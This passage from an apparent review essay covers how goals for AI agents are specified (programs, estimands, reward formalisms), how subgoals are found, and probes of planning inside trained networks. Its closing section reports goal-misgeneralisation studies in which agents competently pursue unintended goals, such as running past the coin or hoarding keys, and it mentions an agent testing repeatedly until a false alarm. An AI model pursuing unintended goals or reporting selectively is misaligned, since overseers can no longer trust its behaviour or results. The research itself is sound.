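Davidson and colleagues then built a system that generates new games by recombining and altering programs. A hundred people rated its games alongside human-created ones. Generated games of the same general kinds as the human ones scored about the same on all seven questions, though the estimates are imprecise and don't rule out a half-point difference on the five-point scale for how human-like the games seemed. Generated games of new kinds scored 1.4 points lower on that question. The parts of these games made sense separately but sometimes didn't form a coherent whole.

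The study favoured goals that are easy to express as programs, since participants had to include a scoring system and the researchers excluded games that needed too much interpretation. Davidson and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. They suggest using a probability distribution over several programs, which would combine the structure of programs with the kind of uncertainty that assistance games represent.

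### What "find out whether the treatment works" leaves unsaid

Medical statisticians have long had to make goals precise. They call the quantity a study aims to estimate its estimand. An international guideline, ICH E9(R1), which the US drug regulator, the FDA, published as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), tells researchers to define the estimand before a trial and only then choose a statistical method. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) lists an estimand's five attributes. The table applies them to the analyst's comparison of two blood-pressure drugs. It also adds an error tolerance and a stopping rule, because an estimand doesn't specify how certain the answer must be or when to stop looking.

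| Component | What the instruction leaves open | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Which patients? | Adults with high blood pressure who could take either drug |
| Treatment conditions | What is the comparison? | The new drug or the old one, each at its standard dose |
| Endpoint | What should she measure, and when? | Fall in blood pressure after 12 weeks |
| Summary measure | How should she compare the groups? | Difference between the average falls |
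| Intercurrent events | What if patients stop the drug or add another? | Include their results anyway |
| Error tolerance | How often may the answer be wrong? | 5% false alarms, and at least an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference |
| Stopping rule | When does the analysis end? | After one test, once every patient has reached 12 weeks |

Intercurrent events happen after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist. Suppose the old drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points and the new one by 12. Doctors give 30% of the patients on the old drug an extra medicine, which lowers their pressure by another 10. The average fall on the old drug is then 11, and the new drug's advantage is 1 point. If the analyst instead asks what would have happened without the extra medicine, the advantage is 4 points.

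With 1,000 patients in each group and a standard deviation of 15, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.67 points. A test at the 5% level would detect a 1-point advantage only about a third of the time, but it would almost always detect a 4-point one, even with some extra uncertainty about how patients would have fared without the extra medicine. An agent could therefore report that the new drug works or that it found no clear difference, and both reports could be correct answers to the same instruction.

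*From Concept to Claim* summarises five ways to handle such events. Researchers can use all results whether or not the event happened, estimate what would have happened without it, count it as a bad outcome, use only measurements from before it, or study only patients who would avoid it on either treatment. If researchers don't clearly state which they chose, readers may guess wrong. Kahan and colleagues describe an asthma trial that analysed patients in the groups they were originally assigned to, which usually suggests that all results were used. But the researchers treated as missing any measurements taken after a patient stopped the drug or needed rescue medicine. Their method therefore estimated what the drug's effect would have been if everyone had kept taking it and nobody had needed rescue medicine.

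### The cost of a richer goal

One objection is that a detailed goal is harder to specify, check and pursue. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways to state an objective and found none that was both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They suspect that the most expressive options are intractable in general. Reward machines and temporal logic can each express tasks that the other can't. Detailed frameworks also create new disputes. In *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), users of the estimand guideline were still asking how to identify an intercurrent event when treatment starts some time after it is assigned.

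One reply is that people rarely have to write out a whole goal, because they can rely on shared background knowledge. The analyst doesn't need to define blood pressure or explain that patients shouldn't come to harm. Laidlaw and colleagues propose using written task descriptions as the hidden goals in assistance games, with a language model judging success. Davidson and colleagues think language models could translate descriptions into programs. This reduces the work of specifying a goal, but it doesn't make the goal easier to optimise. People with a shared background can also read the same words differently, as the asthma trial shows.

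It therefore makes sense to leave most of a goal in words and formalise the choices that could change the answer. An agent could find these choices by running the planned analysis on simulated data under several readings of the request. It could then ask the analyst about the readings that lead to different conclusions. Using the real results instead would invite selective reporting.

Few tasks need every component in the table below, and a designer can leave out those whose absence would do no harm.

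| Component | Failure without it | Formalism that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Desired outcome | The robot can't tell which cell to reach | Target state or reward |
| Memory of past events | No reward expresses "different colours in the two rooms" | Reward machine or temporal logic |
| Trade-offs | The robot can't weigh parcels against breakages | Weighted sum of rewards |
| Limits and priorities | No penalty per breakage selects the middle route | Constraints or several separate rewards |
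| Completion and giving up | One more parcel is always better | Final stages in a reward machine |
| Doubt about the goal | An assistant commits to the wrong shape | Probability distribution over goals, as in an assistance game |
| Links to observations and actions | "Cell 3" means nothing after the corridor changes | Translation between world models |
| Relations between parts | Sensible rules combine into an incoherent game | Reward-producing program or, less formally, a goal-model |
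| Exact quantity to estimate | The new drug's advantage is 1 point or 4 | Estimand |
| Error tolerance and a rule for ending the analysis | An agent keeps testing until it gets a false alarm | Error rates and a stopping rule set in advance |

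## How are subgoals found, and do trained networks represent them?

Even a full description of a goal doesn't specify what an agent should do first. A robot planning ten steps, with four choices at each, has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 plans to consider. Given the position it should reach after five steps, it can plan each half separately, which leaves 2 × 4⁵ = 2,048 plans. Given waypoints for steps 2, 4, 6 and 8, it has only 5 × 4² = 80.

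The saving depends on having the right waypoints, or subgoals. If the robot has to guess the midpoint and search both halves for each guess, it must find a good midpoint within 511 guesses to do less work than a full search. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find good subgoals with little computation. More recently, they have looked for signs that trained networks learn to find subgoals by themselves.

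### Reducing differences

The General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described in 1959, finds its subgoals by comparing the current state with the goal. It picks a difference between them and looks up a rule that reduces it. If the rule doesn't apply yet, making it apply becomes a subgoal. This method is called means-ends analysis.

The reference page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a trace in which GPS turns the logical statement "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The table shows the main steps.

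| Current statement | Difference from the target | Rule that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P, then Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swap the two sides of "and" |
| (if not P, then Q) and R | "If" instead of "or" | Rewrite "if not P, then Q" as "P or Q" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | Stop |

At the second step, GPS first tried another rule, which doesn't apply to "if" statements. To make it apply, GPS would have had to remove the "if", which was the problem it was already working on. It rejected this subgoal as no easier than the earlier one and tried the next rule. Without such a check, the program could keep creating subgoals forever.

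The procedure is general, but a person has to supply the rules and a table showing which differences each rule reduces. GPS worked only on well-defined problems such as logic proofs and puzzles.

Handling one subgoal at a time can also fail when subgoals interfere. In an example that Gerald Sussman described in the 1970s, block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If a program puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can put B on C. If it puts B on C first, A ends up at the bottom, under both. The solution is to start on the first subgoal by moving C to the table, complete the second by putting B on C, and then return to the first and put A on B.

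### Subgoals from indecision

*SOAR* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1987) describes an architecture that creates a subgoal whenever it can't decide what to do next. Soar stores its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. In each cycle, every rule whose conditions hold takes effect, and the rules can propose moves, reject them or rank one above another. A fixed procedure then tries to pick a move. If it can't, Soar has reached an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it.

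In the eight puzzle, for example, a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board. If three tiles could move into the gap and no rule favours any of them, Soar sets up a subgoal of choosing between them. It may try each move in its memory and score the result. If it has no rule for calculating the score, it reaches another impasse and creates a further subgoal. As soon as it can make the original choice, it drops the remaining work.

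Soar saves the result as a new rule, a process called chunking, so that it doesn't reach the same impasse again. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review, explains that the new rule can include the conditions on which the result depended, so it can apply in other situations that meet those conditions. But chunking sometimes produced rules that were too general, and the 1987 version of Soar couldn't recover from them.

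Soar used the same design for puzzles, theorem proving, language parsing and about a quarter of the functions of R1, a program with 3,300 rules for configuring computers. But people still had to write the starting rules for each task.

### Actions that last many steps

Reinforcement learning agents usually start without hand-written rules. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, let such an agent treat a long course of action as a single choice, which they call an option. An option has three parts:

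- the states in which it can start
- a policy for choosing actions while it runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

An option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. Some options also need a time limit in case the agent gets stuck.

An ordinary action is just an option that lasts one step, so an agent can compare the two directly. The value of an option that lasts k steps is the expected value of

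r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)r_k + γ^k V(s_k),

where the r's are the rewards along the way, γ is the discount factor and V(s_k) is the value of the state in which the option ends. Suppose γ is 0.9 and there are no rewards along the way. An option that takes five steps to reach a doorway worth 0.8 has a value of 0.47. A single step to a state worth 0.5 has a value of 0.45, so the agent should head for the doorway. It doesn't have to finish the option, however. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can do better than its original plan by abandoning an option when another becomes more valuable.

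### Why does a hierarchy help?

In a common later design with two levels, a high-level policy every ten steps or so picks a subgoal, such as a spot on the floor, and a goal-conditioned policy chooses the movements to reach it. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested hierarchical agents on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze or pushes blocks. These agents did well on tasks where non-hierarchical ones made almost no progress.

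To find out why, the researchers trained an ordinary agent on a mixture of its own experience (70%) and the hierarchical agent's (30%). The ordinary agent did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. It could therefore learn a solution made of single joint movements once it had good examples.

In another experiment, five ordinary agents controlled the robot, with one chosen at random every several steps. No policy set subgoals, but this arrangement still matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks.

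| Possible benefit of a hierarchy | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Learning from longer steps | Helps, but an ordinary agent gains as much by adding up rewards over several steps |
| Exploring over longer stretches | Helps, even without a hierarchy |
| Learning about meaningful actions, such as "go to that spot" | Negligible effect |
| Exploring with meaningful actions | Helps, even without a hierarchy |

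Longer stretches help exploration because random movements tend to cancel out. A robot that picks left or right at random at each of 100 steps typically ends up about 10 steps from where it started. If it sticks to each choice for 10 steps, it typically ends up about 32 steps away.

Each of these agents learned a single task, and Nachum and colleagues did not test whether subgoals learned on one task help with others. A general system may benefit most from that kind of transfer. They also found that sharing weights lowered performance here too, when the two policies used one network with separate heads.

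### Where should the subgoals be?

An agent that learns from fixed recordings can't explore, but it still needs subgoals it can reach. An early idea was to look for bottlenecks, such as the doorway between two rooms. In 2001 Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto proposed finding them by searching for states that appear in successful attempts but not in failed ones.

Newer methods often look for a midpoint. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard way to score a candidate subgoal g′ between the current state s and the final goal g:

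C(g′ | s, g) = max{d(s, g′), d(g′, g)},

where d is a distance between states, such as the temporal distance. If the goal is 16 steps away, a subgoal halfway along the route has a cost of 8, and one after four steps has a cost of 12. The halfway point is therefore better, but it is no use if the low-level policy is reliable only over four steps. The paper's own method keeps choosing closer subgoals until it estimates that the low-level policy can reach the next one.

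These distances are estimates, and they are hardest to learn for distant goals, where an agent most needs subgoals. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) points out that the errors that make distant goals difficult can also lead to poor subgoals. One remedy it describes is to train the high-level estimates over several steps at a time, so that fewer updates separate the agent from a distant goal.

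A good subgoal should also have predictable consequences. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) rewards the high-level policy for choosing subgoals that make the agent's progress easier to predict. This made the policy more cautious, and the method outperformed other hierarchical methods on long tasks in changing environments. That caution could be a drawback if the best route is unfamiliar.

Language models can supply subgoals from background knowledge. In *Skill-Latent Rewards* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026), a vision-language model identifies the agent's current subgoal, and a language model writes a reward that fits it. On small grid puzzles that involve unlocking doors, agents learned faster and more reliably with these rewards than with the final reward alone. But these puzzles suit the method, because language models have already learned that keys open doors.

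Researchers still don't agree on what makes a good subgoal. In their overview of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) say it is unclear what counts as good structure and which problems benefit from finding it.

### General-purpose search

People find subgoals even for tasks they have never done. John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, gives the example of someone who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and resolve neighbours' complaints about a party. He argues that people can do this because they have a general-purpose search process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan.

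Such a process can drop most of the constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and then add the other constraints back, instead of generating complete plans and testing each one. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries might first look only for a free hour, and then for a shop near where she will be at that time. Frozen food has to go straight home, so she moves the trip to the end of the day. In a maze, dropping the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line is a rough guide to which way to go.

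Wentworth calls these shortcuts heuristics, and points out that they depend more on the environment than on the goal. A busy person, for example, should look for free time first whether she is planning a holiday or a workout. A general system can therefore reuse the same heuristics for many goals. The search process can also call itself on subgoals. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first run the same search with Sacramento as the destination.

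Wentworth expects trained networks to develop a process like this. He argues that training favours compact solutions, and that one search procedure that accepts many goals is more compact than a separate procedure for each. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the post, added that agents often face new problems, whose answers they can't have memorised.

Another commenter, Ivan Vendrov, agreed that general ways of producing heuristics are a strong reason to expect search, but rejected the argument from compactness. He said training favours small weights rather than short programs. He also said researchers could only halve the size of models such as GPT-3 before performance fell dramatically, so most of the parameters must be essential. (Much smaller models have since outperformed GPT-3, but they were trained on far more data.) Lucius Bushnaq replied that small weights and short descriptions may be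 nearly equivalent, and that being able to remove half the parameters already suggests a lot of freedom.

Vendrov also thought that the argument about subgoals applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same computation repeatedly, and not to transformers.

Leon Lang doubted that search can avoid guessing, because chess players try out moves and judge the results, and something has to propose a solution to each subproblem. Wentworth answered that guessing works for small problems but scales very badly, so most of the work is breaking a large problem into small ones. Lang also pointed out that an agent needs to understand how a problem divides before it can tell which constraints to drop. Oliver Sourbut found the definition too broad, because it seems to include formulas that produce an answer without weighing alternatives.

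A network might also use search without relying on it much. If it compares ten plans and picks the best, most of its ability may come from the process that generated them.

### Looking for plans inside networks

Researchers can test some of these ideas by examining a network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute from each input. A probe is a simple model trained to predict information, such as the agent's next subgoal, from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also change the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

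In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a network that guides a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. They found eleven channels, each a grid of activations, that tracked the cheese's position. By changing a single activation in one channel, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose, without retraining the network. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner, where the cheese had been during training. The network therefore has a goal representation that people can edit, but other factors also affect where the mouse goes.

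The video game Sokoban requires longer plans. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game from rewards, with no separate search program. For each square, their probes predicted which direction the agent would next enter from and which direction it would next push a box off. When the researchers added the activation pattern for a different route, the agent usually took that route, even if it was longer.

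Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some channels store future pushes, and the connections between them extend the plan square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a plan runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can form. This is much like the search Wentworth describes, but its goals can only be positions on a Sokoban board.

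Vendrov's doubts concerned transformers, which pass each input through a fixed number of layers. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found that a transformer can still look a few moves ahead. They studied the network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero without its usual search. For each puzzle, they replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly different position, and measured how much this reduced the network's preference for the best move. The squares that mattered most included the destination of the player's next move after the best move. A probe predicted that later move with 92% accuracy.

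Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker one could not, so their results don't show how often the stronger network looks ahead in ordinary play. In 2025 Diogo Cruz found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative sequences. Cruz also found that this varies greatly between positions.

Language models sometimes choose a word in advance. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations contained patterns for "rabbit" and "habit". The line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they added the pattern for "green", the line ended in "green". The planned word also influenced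 the words before it.

Later in 2025, Jatin Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, wrote the same kind of rhyme without choosing the final word in advance, though it sometimes planned ahead when writing code.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) looks for subgoals inside trained networks. The networks learned to predict the actions of agents that visit coloured places in a particular order, either in a grid world or as a simulated four-legged robot. The training data recorded what the agents saw and did, but not their goals. In the grid world, a probe of the network's activations could still identify the current subgoal, and the probe's confidence increased as the agent moved.

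The researchers then trained a small controller for each subgoal. It changes the activations e in one layer by

e ← e + Ue,

where U is a matrix that training adjusts while the network's own weights stay fixed. When the researchers switched on the controllers in the right order, the network usually completed the task, even with longer sequences and new orders. The controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although the probe could identify the subgoal right up to the last layer. A likely reason is that the later layers turn the subgoal into a particular movement, so a change there comes too late.

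Next, Kobayashi and colleagues trained another network, without subgoal labels, to produce controllers and decide when to switch between them. Each controller works much like an option: it has its own behaviour and a stopping point. Reinforcement learning could then select whole controllers rather than single actions, and this succeeded on tasks with rare rewards where ordinary fine-tuning failed. The researchers had built these tasks around clear subgoals, so the method may work less well on tasks without obvious divisions.

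### When a network learns the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, a network remains competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. This can happen even if the reward is correct, because two different goals may lead to the same behaviour throughout training.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. This is the same kind of mistake as seeing only strings that begin with 0 and concluding that every label is 0. Moving the coin in even a small percentage of training levels made the failure much less common, but developers must first realise that the coin's position matters.

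The maze network comes from the same study. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, and in new mazes the mouse it controlled sometimes went to that corner instead of to the cheese. Mini, Turner and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

Misgeneralisation can also occur in language models without any change to their weights. In 2022 Rohin Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher example conversations in which an assistant evaluates an expression. Each expression had two unknowns, and the assistant asked the user for both values before answering. When then given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher often generated an unnecessary question.

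A network can also learn to pursue a subgoal for its own sake. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent received rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. Tests with few keys would not have revealed the problem, because an agent whose only goal was to open chests would have behaved much the same.
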